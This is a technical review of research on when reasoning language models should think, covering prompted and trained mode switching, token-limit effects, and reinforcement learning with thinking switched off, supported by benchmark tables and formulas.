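| Model | Never think | Always think | Prompted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 18.7% (14.0k tokens) | 11.8% (26.6k) | 13.2% (29.2k) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 24.5% (0.8k) | 36.4% (19.7k) | 32.9% (4.0k) |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 27.0% (0.9k) | 51.5% (13.5k) | 46.3% (8.2k) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 63.7% (1.7k) | 67.4% (3.2k) | 74.7% (3.3k) |
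| Kimi K2.5 (1.1T) | 72.3% (2.4k) | 73.9% (8.9k) | 80.8% (7.4k) |

Prompted choice lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B by 3.5 and 5.2 points compared with always thinking, so Ning and colleagues' description of it as a "win-win" doesn't hold for these two models. Many users would accept that loss because prompted choice also cut token use by 80% and 39%, respectively. On the two largest models, prompted choice beat both fixed modes by about seven points.

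It isn't clear that choosing a mode produced those gains. When prompted to choose a mode, DeepSeek-V3.1 used as many tokens as when it always thought, so it can't have saved much by skipping reasoning traces. The system prompt also tells the model that it is an expert and should work through complex problems step by step. A fairer baseline would give the always-thinking model those same instructions without the choice of mode.

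### The low scores for thinking on code

Qwen3.5-9B solved 60 of the 167 LiveCodeBench problems with thinking off and 36 with it on. Unfinished responses could explain the gap. Ning and colleagues limited each response to 32,768 tokens, and the model always picked the most probable next token, which can trap a long trace in a loop. A response that reaches the limit before the model writes its program counts as wrong. The paper doesn't report how many responses reached the limit, but given the mean length of 16,100 tokens, at most about half could have.

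Output limits can have an effect of this size. In *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 under several limits. When the limit rose from 16K to 64K tokens, the share of responses cut off fell from 56% to 1% and accuracy rose from 42.6% to 68.5%.

Other results from Ning and colleagues also suggest that thinking itself isn't the problem. Three methods that keep thinking on but give it a token budget scored 44% to 46% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 36% for never thinking. One of them, S1, sets the budget at 16,384 tokens, but it isn't a clean test of a cap because its MATH500 responses were much longer than those of ordinary thinking mode.

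The retrying method's results give another reason to doubt the baseline. An attempt at a LiveCodeBench problem averages 5,000 tokens without thinking and 16,100 with it, so using both modes on every problem would average about 21,100. The method averaged 20,800, so it must have redone nearly all the long problems in thinking mode. Yet it scored 43.1%, while always thinking scored 21.6%. The lower score is therefore more likely a fault of the test setup than evidence that thinking makes the model worse at programming. The limit probably also hurt Qwen3.5-2B, whose thinking-mode responses averaged 26,600 tokens.

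Without the two code benchmarks, always thinking beats never thinking by 5.5 points on Qwen3.5-9B instead of losing by 1.5. Prompted choice still leads always thinking by 6.3 points on the other three benchmarks. But over all five, S1 matches prompted choice at 47.6%, though it saves almost no tokens.

Budget-Guidance, which states a fixed budget in the prompt, reached 51.4% with about as many tokens as prompted choice. Its advantage comes entirely from code tasks. The prompt set a budget of 512 tokens, but the model used about 12,400, so the budget encouraged shorter output without enforcing the limit.

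### How much training saves

Ning and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on mathematics problems in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning used the shortest correct response to each problem. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trained on pairs in which that response was preferred to a longer or wrong one. GRPO used the reward

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1 + 0.5\,\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{t}{t_{\text{ref}}}\right)\right),$$

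where $t$ is the response's length and $t_{\text{ref}}$ the length when the model always thinks. A correct response of half the usual length earns 1.25, and a wrong one earns nothing at any length.

| | Untrained | Supervised | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted choice | 47.6% (12.4k) | 47.8% (10.4k) | 48.3% (9.7k) | 47.9% (8.5k) |
| Routing | 44.1% (14.3k) | 44.5% (9.9k) | 44.8% (8.0k) | 44.6% (5.0k) |
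| Retrying | 45.8% (21.2k) | 44.7% (16.0k) | 45.2% (14.9k) | 44.9% (14.1k) |

The paper reports that training cut token use by 12% to 65% but changed accuracy by about a point at most. (The smallest cut in the table's averages is 16%.) One would expect this from examples and rewards that favour short correct answers.

Ning and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learns when to skip unnecessary reasoning. But it could also be learning to write shorter traces, and the token totals don't separate the two. The routing results don't settle this either, even though GRPO trained only the router and left the answering model frozen. On AIME, the answering model averages 23,100 tokens with thinking and 12,800 without, but the trained router reduced the average to 7,100. Choosing between those two modes can't produce an average below both, so if the figures are right, the router must have relied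 on its third option, a trace with a budget of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens.

There is some reason to doubt the AIME figures. Each switching method's AIME accuracy is exactly the same before training and after each of the three kinds of training, even where the responses became much shorter. With 30 problems, one would expect the score to change by a problem or two.

The outcome also depends on how developers build the training examples. *Ada-RS* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to make tool calls and found that DPO with simple preference pairs left it thinking every time. Supervised fine-tuning reduced that to about half the time, and filtering the candidate responses with a reward for efficiency reduced it much further.

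### Three trained switchers on the same tests

Xu and colleagues reran AdaptThink, AutoThink and Thinkless on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BeyondAIME (a harder set of competition problems) and GPQA Diamond, with a limit of 32K tokens. The table compares each switcher with its own starting model in thinking mode, because the released models don't all have the same starting model. One version of AutoThink was trained from DeepScaleR-1.5B, which is stronger than DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model, so part of its high score comes from the starting model.

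| Switcher | Starting model | Accuracy, all four tests | Accuracy, mathematics only | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink, δ = 0.05 | DeepSeek 1.5B | 19.4% → 18.9% | 20.4% → 20.2% | 14.3k → 6.5k |
| AutoThink | DeepSeek 1.5B | 19.4% → 20.6% | 20.4% → 21.6% | 14.3k → 8.7k |
| Thinkless | DeepSeek 1.5B | 19.4% → 20.2% | 20.4% → 20.2% | 14.3k → 11.7k |
| AutoThink | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 25.4% → 26.7% | 27.5% → 26.5% | not given → 7.4k |

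Xu and colleagues list Thinkless as trained from DeepScaleR-1.5B, which would turn its small gain into a loss of five points. But Fang and colleagues say they started from DeepSeek's model and trained it on the DeepScaleR dataset. The mix-up probably happened because the DeepScaleR model and dataset share a name.

The mathematics column is more reliable than the GPQA column. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, but DeepSeek's model scored only 16.3%. Many of its responses must have ended without a scorable answer. A model that switches modes can gain on such a test just by finishing its responses more often.

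On mathematics, no switcher's score differed from its starting model's by more than about a point, while the switchers trained from DeepSeek's model used 18% to 55% fewer tokens across all four tests. The 2.4-point gain reported in *AdaptThink* doesn't appear in the rerun, which leaves out the grade-school problems that contributed the most to it. On AIME 2024, the original paper reported a gain of 1.6 points and the rerun showed a loss of 1.5, both small enough to be noise.

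With thinking off and no further training, DeepSeek's model scored only 8.0% over the four tests. Laser, which rewards short responses without training a choice of mode, scored 21.5% with 6,900 tokens. It was at least as accurate as the three switchers trained from the same model, and only AdaptThink used fewer tokens. Xu and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning with thinking switched off, did better still.

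### Picking the right questions

Trained switchers think more on harder questions. The model in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) skipped thinking on up to 77.6% of MATH500 and thought more often on AIME and the harder levels of MATH500. This shows that it can recognise difficulty, but thinking doesn't always help on hard questions. The untrained router of Ning and colleagues sent 93% of GPQA questions to thinking mode, although thinking on GPQA takes five times as many tokens and adds only 1.5 points.

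The choice of mode hardly affects accuracy on many questions. *AdaptThink* sampled 16 responses in each mode from DeepSeek's 7B model for every MATH500 problem. At the four easier levels, thinking raised the success rate on fewer than half of the problems. A model that chooses modes badly can therefore still score well on such a test.

A stricter test compares the model's choices with random ones. If accuracy is $a_T$ with thinking and $a_N$ without, skipping a random share $s$ of the traces gives an expected accuracy of

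$$a_T - s\,(a_T - a_N).$$

*The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures needed for this comparison. It uses several methods to choose a mode before any reasoning, without training the model itself. Some ask the model how confident it is or whether it needs to reason. Others make it give a trial answer at once and measure how certain it is of each token. The next table applies the formula to the paper's results for DeepSeek's 7B model. With thinking always on, the model scored 93.0% on MATH500 and 47.5% on GPQA.

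| How the mode is chosen | MATH500: skipped | Accuracy | Random skipping | GPQA: skipped | Accuracy | Random skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 76.8% | 82.6% | 81.5% | 54.5% | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| Asked whether to reason | 26.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 20.7% | 38.9% | 41.6% |
| Trial answer, probability | 8.4% | 93.2% | 91.7% | 4.0% | 47.0% | 46.4% |
| Trial answer, entropy | 8.4% | 92.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 39.9% |

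On MATH500, every method beat random skipping by only about a point. On GPQA, asking the model whether to think did no better than random skipping, while using the entropy of a trial answer did eight points better. Tan and colleagues found that such internal signals worked better than prompts in most settings but were unstable. On the 32B model, the two modes differed little because the model reasoned at length even with its thinking block closed. On AIME, it wrote 25% more that way than in thinking mode.

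Prompted choice succeeded on Qwen3.5-9B, where the model could start a brief trace and continue if the problem turned out to be hard. The poor results for asking the model don't contradict this, because in these tests it had to decide before doing any work.

Fang and colleagues compared Thinkless with a router that chose the mode at random. On MATH500, the random router used thinking mode on 48% of problems and scored 76.1%. Thinkless used it about as often and scored 81.8%. The gap may overstate how well Thinkless chooses, because reinforcement learning also improved its answers. A third system, with a separate 7B model judging difficulty, scored 79.5% and used thinking mode on only 25% of problems.

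The 7B judge also did slightly better than Thinkless on GSM8K, scoring 85.9% against 84.2%. A small mathematics chat model that never thinks scored 85.7% with fewer tokens than either. On AIME, the judge sent fewer than half of the problems to thinking mode and scored 16.7%, while Thinkless used thinking mode on all of them and scored 27.3%. Thinkless had learned in training that these problems were hard for a 1.5B model, but the separate judge often failed to classify them that way.

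### When thinking lowers accuracy

The better mode can depend on the prompt as well as the question. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested models on simple letter operations, such as counting characters or recognising palindromes. They asked Qwen3.6-27B whether each of 800 strings was a palindrome, with zero, one or four worked examples in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
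|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Thinking helped when there were no examples and hurt when there were some. With four examples, the published statistics imply that the model answered correctly on 55 strings only with thinking off, and on two only with thinking on. Nearly all the errors were missed palindromes. The model's answers were always in a readable format, so formatting errors can't explain the difference.

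Larni and colleagues suggest that the trace interferes with a decision the model can already make. The examples may also have discouraged careful reasoning, because each one shows a question followed directly by its answer. That would explain why thinking made results worse only when the prompt contained examples, but the paper doesn't report the lengths of Qwen's traces. The two modes also had different output limits.

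Gemma4-31B scored almost the same in both modes on four of the six tasks, and Larni and colleagues take this to mean that its thinking trace adds nothing useful. But their cost table lists an average of zero thinking tokens for Gemma, so it may not have thought at all. The count could be a logging error, because the table also lists zero on several tasks for GPT-OSS-20B, which they ran only in thinking mode.

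### The quality of the remaining thinking

A trained switcher uses thinking mode mainly for harder questions, so its accuracy in that mode can fall during training, as Fang and colleagues observed, even if its thinking hasn't gotten worse. Comparing thinking-mode accuracy before and after training is fair only if the model thinks about the same questions both times.

Thinkless on AIME 2024 meets this condition, because it thought on every problem. Its accuracy was nearly unchanged in the original tests. In Xu and colleagues' rerun, it scored 28.4% against the original model's 29.6%, with responses 32% shorter. Both gaps are well within noise on 30 problems. Shorter thinking appears to work about as well as the original at this size, though 30 problems are too few to rule out a loss of several points.

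Averages can also hide losses on particular kinds of problem. After GRPO training with prompted choice, Qwen3.5-9B's responses on MATH500 shrank from 6,500 to 4,100 tokens and its accuracy rose slightly. But when Ning and colleagues read individual responses, they found the model sometimes summarised a long argument instead of working through it, which occasionally led to errors on problems that needed four or more steps.

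## Reinforcement learning with thinking switched off

Trained switchers still practise long reasoning on the questions they judge to be hard. Xu and colleagues took that practice away. They trained reasoning models with an empty think block in every prompt, then tested them with thinking on, and the long reasoning was usually as good as before or better. They call the method Thinking-Free Policy Initialization, because they designed it as a cheap stage to run before ordinary reinforcement learning. ("Policy" is the technical term for the model in training.)

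### The training procedure

Each training step uses 256 mathematics problems from Polaris-53K, a public collection of about 53,000. The prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step and ends with an empty think block, so any working has to go in the visible answer. The model generates eight responses to each problem. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so it does not favour short responses. The algorithm is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards any problem whose eight responses are all right or all wrong.

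The thinking prompt never appears in training. Any change in thinking mode therefore has to come through the weights that the two modes share.

The researchers limit response length and raise the limit in three stages, from 4K to 8K to 16K tokens for Qwen3-4B and from 2K to 4K to 8K for DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B distilled models. These low limits are workable because the empty block makes responses much shorter. Before this training, Qwen3-4B averages 22,300 tokens on AIME 2025 with thinking on and 5,500 with it off.

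To choose the starting limit, the researchers counted the problems that Qwen3-4B solved in some but not all of eight attempts, which are the ones DAPO can use. There were about 28,000 at 4K and 29,000 at 8K. Starting at 8K would have slowed each step and added few usable problems.

### What a 4K limit does to long traces

Ordinary training with thinking on does badly under the same limit. The next table compares two versions of Qwen3-4B after 100 training steps at the 4K limit. All scores are from thinking mode with a 48K-token limit. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

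| | Before training | Trained with thinking on | Trained with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.6% | 49.2% | 75.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.3% | 36.0% | 67.8% |
| BeyondAIME | 43.4% | 22.6% | 42.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8% | 51.4% | 57.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 54.9% | 44.0% | 55.3% |
| IFEval | 64.9% | 64.5% | 66.0% |
| Average | 60.3% | 44.6% | 60.8% |

Xu and colleagues' summary says that on AIME 2025, ordinary training reduced accuracy by more than 40%, while thinking-free training raised it by about 2% with about 20% fewer tokens. The 40% is a relative figure; in the table, accuracy fell by 32 points, or 47% of the original score. The 2% gain matches the AIME 2024 row, but thinking-free training lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by half a point. At this stage, thinking-free training preserved long reasoning without clearly improving it, and it shortened responses by 23% on both AIME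 sets.

The harm comes from how the reward treats an unfinished response. Suppose a model in thinking mode writes four responses to one problem.

| Response | Full length (tokens) | Final answer | Reward, no limit | Advantage, no limit | Reward, 4K limit | Advantage, 4K limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | Correct | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 3,500 | Wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |
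| C | 9,000 | Correct | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 14,000 | Correct | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |

The limit cuts C and D off before they reach an answer, so they get the same reward as B, whose answer is wrong. Training then makes all the text before the cut less likely, including the correct steps. If A had also run past 4,000 tokens, every reward would be 0 and DAPO would drop the problem. The model therefore learns mainly from problems easy enough for some traces to fit within the limit, and on those problems short traces get higher rewards. It apparently also writes short traces on AIME, where it needs longer ones.

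Thinking-free training has the same length limit, but far more responses fit within it. When a response exceeds the limit, the penalty applies to text after an empty thinking block, so it affects long reasoning traces only indirectly.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, measured how often a short token limit makes a correct response fail. They took responses of up to 8K tokens from DeepScaleR-1.5B and cut them to 4K. About 29% of the correct responses then failed. Most of these had lost only the boxed answer or the last few steps.

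They also trained DeepScaleR at 4K with plain GRPO. Responses kept getting shorter, while accuracy held up at first, then became erratic and declined. Their selected checkpoint still averaged 53.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.4% before training, so a 4K limit doesn't always cause a collapse. DeepScaleR had already been trained at 8K, which may have prepared it for the shorter limit. The tests also allowed only 8K tokens, which favours shorter responses. Under that limit the original DeepScaleR solved 33.8% of AIME 2024, compared with 37.8% when Xu and colleagues allowed it 32K.

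Lower token limits do more damage. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), which introduced the Laser method, reports that a training limit of 8,192 tokens lowered the AIME score by 4.1 points and a limit of 4,096 lowered it by 9.7. Early in training, more than 45% of rollouts reached the limit.

Starting with a short limit and raising it later can work if the starting limit is long enough. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, reports that DeepScaleR's developers raised the limit from 8K to 16K to 24K and saw improvement at every step. Another possible remedy is loss masking, which would spare unfinished responses from the penalty. The team behind Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model, tried this, found that it didn't help in later stages, and left it out.

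### Results at equal cost

Xu and colleagues compared all three stages of thinking-free training with direct training, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with thinking on and a long token limit from the start (32K for Qwen3-4B and 16K for the DeepSeek models). Both methods got the same computing time. The table gives thinking-mode averages over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Direct training | Thinking-free training |
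|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 22.0% | 25.3% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3% | 60.2% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 42.2% | 43.0% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.8% | 66.9% | 67.8% |

For Qwen3-4B, direct training completed only 20 steps in the same computing time that thinking-free training took to complete 220. The 60.2% comes from a run that had barely begun, so it reflects how much computing time direct training needs rather than how well it eventually works.

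GPQA Diamond inflates the gains of the two DeepSeek models. After the first 2K stage, the 7B model's score on it rose from 36.9% to 49.0%, and the 1.5B model's from 16.3% to 29.3%. Brief training on mathematics is unlikely to have taught the models that much science. More likely, they finished more of their responses, as the models trained to switch may have done on the same test. On the three mathematics benchmarks alone, thinking-free training raised the 1.5B model's score by 7.8 points, the 7B model's by 5.5 and Qwen3-4B's by 4.0. Direct training raised them by 3.9, 1.2 and 0.3.

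Qwen3-14B gains only one point. The researchers suspect that the training problems were too easy for it. The model already solved more than 78% of them, which left only about 30% of the data usable. A larger model may also have less to gain from this kind of training, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Thinking-free training still shortened Qwen3-14B's thinking-mode responses from 17,100 to 14,100 tokens, while direct training lengthened them to 18,500.

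Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, one of the separate thinking models that Qwen released after splitting its hybrid models, had no non-thinking mode to train in. Its score rose from 84.7% to 89.0% on AIME 2024 and from 62.4% to 65.5% on LiveCodeBench, but fell by 1.3 points on IFEval.

### A control with the same stages

The researchers tested whether the gains came from raising the limit in stages rather than from the empty block. They gave Qwen3-4B direct training on the same 4K, 8K and 16K schedule, with the same number of steps and slightly more computing time. Its average fell to 44.6% after the 4K stage, then rose to 48.9% and 52.9%, still more than seven points below the untrained model. Only the prompt format differed between the two runs, so this is the clearest evidence that the empty block protects long reasoning from a short limit. The model was still improving when direct training stopped,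 so we can't tell whether the damage was permanent.

Thinking-free training also worked without the early stages. Training with only the 8K and 16K stages averaged 62.4%, and training with only the 16K stage averaged 61.9%, compared with 63.8% for all three stages. Much of the difference comes from IFEval. On mathematics, the three schedules scored within a point of each other.

### Longer training, and both methods together

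Direct training looks better when it runs longer. The next table compares thinking-free training alone, a long direct run, and thinking-free training followed by ordinary training, which together use about as much compute as the long direct run. The mathematics column is the mean score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME.

| Model | Training | GPU hours | Six-benchmark average | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
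| DeepSeek 1.5B | Thinking-free only | 2,660 | 29.2% | 28.2% |
| | Long direct run | 5,170 | 27.0% | 26.2% |
| | Thinking-free, then ordinary | 5,160 | 30.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Thinking-free only | 1,790 | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| | Long direct run | 15,700 | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| | Thinking-free, then ordinary | 15,400 | 65.7% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | Thinking-free only | 3,500 | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| | Long direct run | 10,100 | 46.2% | 46.8% |
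| | Thinking-free, then ordinary | 10,000 | 48.7% | 48.5% |

On Qwen3-4B, thinking-free training matched the long direct run in mathematics using about a ninth of the computing time. On the 7B model, the long direct run was slightly better in mathematics, and thinking-free training scored higher overall only because of GPQA.

The combination did best on all three models. Ordinary training added less than a point to the two DeepSeek averages, but it added two or three points in mathematics on every model. The thinking-free stages also reduced the compute needed for the later ordinary training, because rollouts were shorter. The 1.5B model's started at 6,000 tokens instead of more than 9,000.

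These scores are averages over many responses, 32 for each AIME problem, so sampling noise is modest. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, the combination's lead over the long direct run (76.0% against 71.5%) is at least twice the standard error. However, the scores don't show how much the results would change in a second training run. The strongest support for the result is that the combination came out ahead on three models.

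### Why practice without thinking might help thinking

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations, both based on the 1.5B model. The first is that the model learns to check its work in the visible answer and then does the same inside its traces. They split responses into steps and measured the share of steps containing phrases such as "wait" or "let me verify", both in non-thinking answers to the training problems and in thinking-mode responses to AIME 2025. In both, the share dropped quickly in the first stage, grew steadily in the next and rose sharply in the last.

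The two curves could move together without one skill causing the other. Both come from the same weights, and both could be responding to the limit, which discourages checking when it is tight and allows more when it is loose. In the opening stage, checking declined while thinking-mode accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 23.0% to 26.9%, which also counts against a causal link. A better test would be to stop the model from learning to check its visible answers and see whether the thinking-mode gain disappears.

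The other explanation is that thinking-free training changes the weights in much the same way as direct training. The researchers projected the weights of several checkpoints onto the two directions in which the checkpoints varied most. In this projection, the thinking-free model's weights follow a wide detour but end near those of the model from the direct run.

Projection can only shrink distances. If $P$ projects onto two dimensions, then for any two sets of weights $a$ and $b$,

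$$\lVert P(a-b)\rVert \le \lVert a-b\rVert.$$

Models that are far apart in the picture really are far apart, but models that look close may still differ greatly, because the picture leaves out many of the dimensions of a model with 1.5 billion weights.

The researchers also compared the updates in every layer, which is better evidence because it uses all the weights. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights, $\theta_F$ for the thinking-free model's and $\theta_D$ for the directly trained model's, they computed the cosine similarity

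$$\frac{(\theta_F-\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_D-\theta_0)}{\lVert\theta_F-\theta_0\rVert\,\lVert\theta_D-\theta_0\rVert}.$$

This measure is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It rose during training in nearly all layers, so the updates share a component, but two runs that reward correct answers to the same mathematics problems would probably share one. We also don't know whether the shared component produces the better reasoning. The thinking-free model scored higher than the directly trained one, and that advantage must come from a difference between the two updates.

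A simpler possibility is that the model was practising long reasoning throughout, even with thinking switched off. By the last stage, Qwen3-4B's non-thinking answers averaged 9,900 tokens and scored 60.0% over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BeyondAIME and GPQA Diamond, close to the 60.5% that the original model scored in thinking mode with 18,600 tokens. Zhu and colleagues argue that such gains come largely from reactivating the original thinking mode. Qwen3-4B's thinking-mode average also rose most in this stage, from 61.0% to 63.8%. The 1.5B model fits this explanation less well, because about half of its gain in mathematics came in the 2K stage, when its non-thinking answers averaged only 1,300 tokens.

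In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest a different cause. They found that Qwen3-8B's entropy was low throughout training in thinking mode, presumably because earlier training had fixed the form of its reasoning traces. With thinking off, entropy stayed higher. Higher entropy means more varied responses, which give reinforcement learning more to select from, though here too the evidence is only correlational.

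The trained model still used its thinking mode normally, without the long visible answers it wrote when thinking was switched off. In the 1.5B model's thinking-mode responses, the solution after the closing marker stayed at 500 to 580 tokens while the whole response got shorter.

### Replications and contrary results

Yang and colleagues also provide the closest thing to an independent replication. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO, once with thinking on and once with it off, and tested all the models with thinking on. They trained on 5,000 mathematics problems for AIME and 5,000 science questions for GPQA. The limit was 16K tokens throughout.

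| Model | Test | Before training | Trained with thinking on | Trained with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AIME | 71.6% (16,847 tokens) | 69.8% (13,330) | 72.0% (18,980) |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 60.9% (9,008) | 58.5% (9,413) | 59.6% (9,047) |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 68.7% (16,699) | 61.1% (13,347) | 69.3% (20,551) |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA | 53.2% (8,729) | 47.3% (10,481) | 48.7% (10,774) |

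Training with thinking off gave better results than training with thinking on in all four comparisons, as it did for Xu and colleagues. But it didn't improve on the original models. AIME scores rose by about half a point, too little to count as a gain, and GPQA scores fell by 1.3 and 4.5 points. Training with thinking on lowered GPQA scores even more, so the science questions or the training settings probably explain at least part of the drop.

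The AIME responses also became 13% and 23% longer, whereas Xu and colleagues found shorter ones. In their runs, Qwen3-4B's thinking-mode responses shortened during the 4K stage and grew again at 16K, so the tight early limit seems to have shortened them, rather than switching thinking off.

*Mid-Think* got its best thinking-mode scores by training with a hybrid prompt, rather than with thinking switched fully on or off. The prompt has an empty think block followed by a new tag and the word "Okay", which typically opens a Qwen3 trace, and it produces traces of medium length. After this training, Qwen3-8B scored 72.4% on AIME and 61.1% on GPQA, and Qwen3-4B scored 69.6% and 55.3%. These scores are only slightly higher than those from training with thinking off on AIME, but 1.5 and 6.6 points higher on GPQA.

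Two further results suggest that a model's thinking mode can remain largely intact when training targets the other mode. Liu and Honavar found that Qwen3-8B's thinking-mode activations moved little during reinforcement learning with thinking off. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) instead trained Qwen3-8B by distillation from a copy of itself in thinking mode. The researchers picked the checkpoints with the best non-thinking results, then tested them with thinking on. The two versions averaged 64.5% and 64.4% over three sets of competition problems, up from 62.5%. With 12 responses to each problem, a two-point gain is about the size of the sampling error, so we can safely conclude only that thinking mode didn't get noticeably worse.

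Studies differ in whether a model with thinking switched off can still reason in its answer. Xu and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning there, while *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) allowed only a short phrase or an option letter. That paper studies theory-of-mind tasks, in which a model works out what people believe or want, and concludes that reinforcement learning on such tasks must include reasoning to be effective. This doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues, whose models could still reason in their answers.

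*Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) also uses the stricter version, in this case on vision-language models. Its prompt forbids any thinking, and it rewards only answers that match the label exactly. It cites evidence that this kind of training can beat thinking-based training on classification, especially in smaller models. Recognising images may need little reasoning, so success there doesn't show whether the same training would leave long mathematical reasoning intact.

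The evidence that training with thinking switched off preserves long reasoning is therefore narrow. It comes mostly from mathematics training on models of up to 14B parameters that could already reason at length and still had room to write out their working in the answer. For Qwen3-4B, the mathematics training also improved performance on other tasks somewhat, by 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond, 2.1 on LiveCodeBench and 5.3 on IFEval. None of these experiments tested whether training with thinking off could teach long reasoning to a model that had never learned it.

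## What non-thinking training changes inside the model

A model trained with thinking switched off becomes more accurate in that mode. It may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may have started putting the long reasoning of its thinking mode into its visible answers. Wang and colleagues found this leakage after supervised training alone, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that it accounts for most of the gain from reinforcement learning.

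Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B were trained with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17k, a public set of about 17,000 math problems, with an empty think block in every prompt. After 67 steps, roughly one pass through the problems, the 8B model's non-thinking accuracy on 90 AIME problems had risen from 17% to 43%. All three models' answers also changed in character.

| Before → after training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
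|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 2,500 → 4,700 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,700 → 7,200 |
| Reflection words per response | 1.2 → 3.3 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.3 → 13.0 |
| Think win rate | 50% → 84% | 50% → 86% | 50% → 94% |
| Activation shift | 0 → 0.21 | 0 → 0.40 | 0 → 0.56 |

In thinking mode, the original models write 16,000 to 18,000 tokens and 120 to 130 reflection words per response. The trained 8B model's answers are still well short of that, with about 1.8 reflection words per thousand tokens, compared with 0.5 before training and about 7 in thinking mode.

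### Measuring resemblance to thinking

The think win rate uses the original model, $\pi_0$, as a judge. For each token of a response $y$, the judge computes a probability twice, once after the thinking prompt $p_T$ and once after the non-thinking prompt $p_N$, which ends with the empty block. The response's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, averaged over its tokens:

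$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log \frac{\pi_0(y_t \mid p_T, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid p_N, y_{<t})}.$$

A positive score means that the text is more probable inside a reasoning trace than after an empty block. The win rate is the probability that a response from the trained model scores higher than a non-thinking response $y'$ from the original model, with ties counting half:

$$\text{TWR} = P\bigl[s(y) > s(y')\bigr] + \tfrac12\, P\bigl[s(y) = s(y')\bigr].$$

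The win rate is 50% by construction for the original model's non-thinking answers, and 100% for its traces. An answer wins a comparison even if its score is only slightly higher, so the trained 8B model's win rate of 94% doesn't mean that its answers are 94% of the way to a trace. The average scores of traces and non-thinking answers differ by only about 0.08, equivalent to a change of about 8% in the relative probability of each token.

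The activation shift measures a change inside the network. At each layer, the model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Zhu and colleagues gave the models the same recorded answers to read and averaged the activations at the middle layer. The text was the same each time, so any difference came from the prompt or the weights. With $\bar h$ for this average and $\pi_1$ for the trained model,

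$$v = \bar h(\pi_0, p_T) - \bar h(\pi_0, p_N), \qquad \delta = \bar h(\pi_1, p_N) - \bar h(\pi_0, p_N), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\delta \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}.$$

The vector $v$ is the thinking direction, the change in activations when the original model goes from non-thinking to thinking mode. $\delta$ is the change training made to the activations in non-thinking mode. The shift $\alpha$ is 1 if training moved the activations as far along the thinking direction as the mode switch does, and 0 if it didn't move them along that direction.

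Suppose activations had only two numbers, with $v = (4, 0)$ and $\delta = (2, 2)$. Then $\alpha = 8/16 = 0.5$, but the activations also moved just as far at right angles to $v$. The trained 8B model is close to this case. Its activations moved 0.56 of the length of $v$ along the thinking direction and 0.58 at right angles to it, so a large part of what training changed is unrelated to this direction.

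### Enlarging the weight update

A model that had learned new skills might also write longer answers that resemble thinking, so these measures can't show where the gain comes from. Zhu and colleagues therefore intervened on the model itself.

Training changed the 8B model's weights from $W_0$ to $W_0 + \Delta W$. The researchers multiplied this change by a factor $c$, without further training, and tested the model with weights $W_0 + c\,\Delta W$ in non-thinking mode.

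| $c$ | Accuracy | Length (tokens) | Finished within 32K | Contains a closing thinking marker | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8% | 7,700 | 100% | 0% | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 57.2% | 10,500 | 97% | 6% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 69.4% | 14,200 | 90% | 19% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 72.2% | 19,200 | 82% | 51% | 1.25 |
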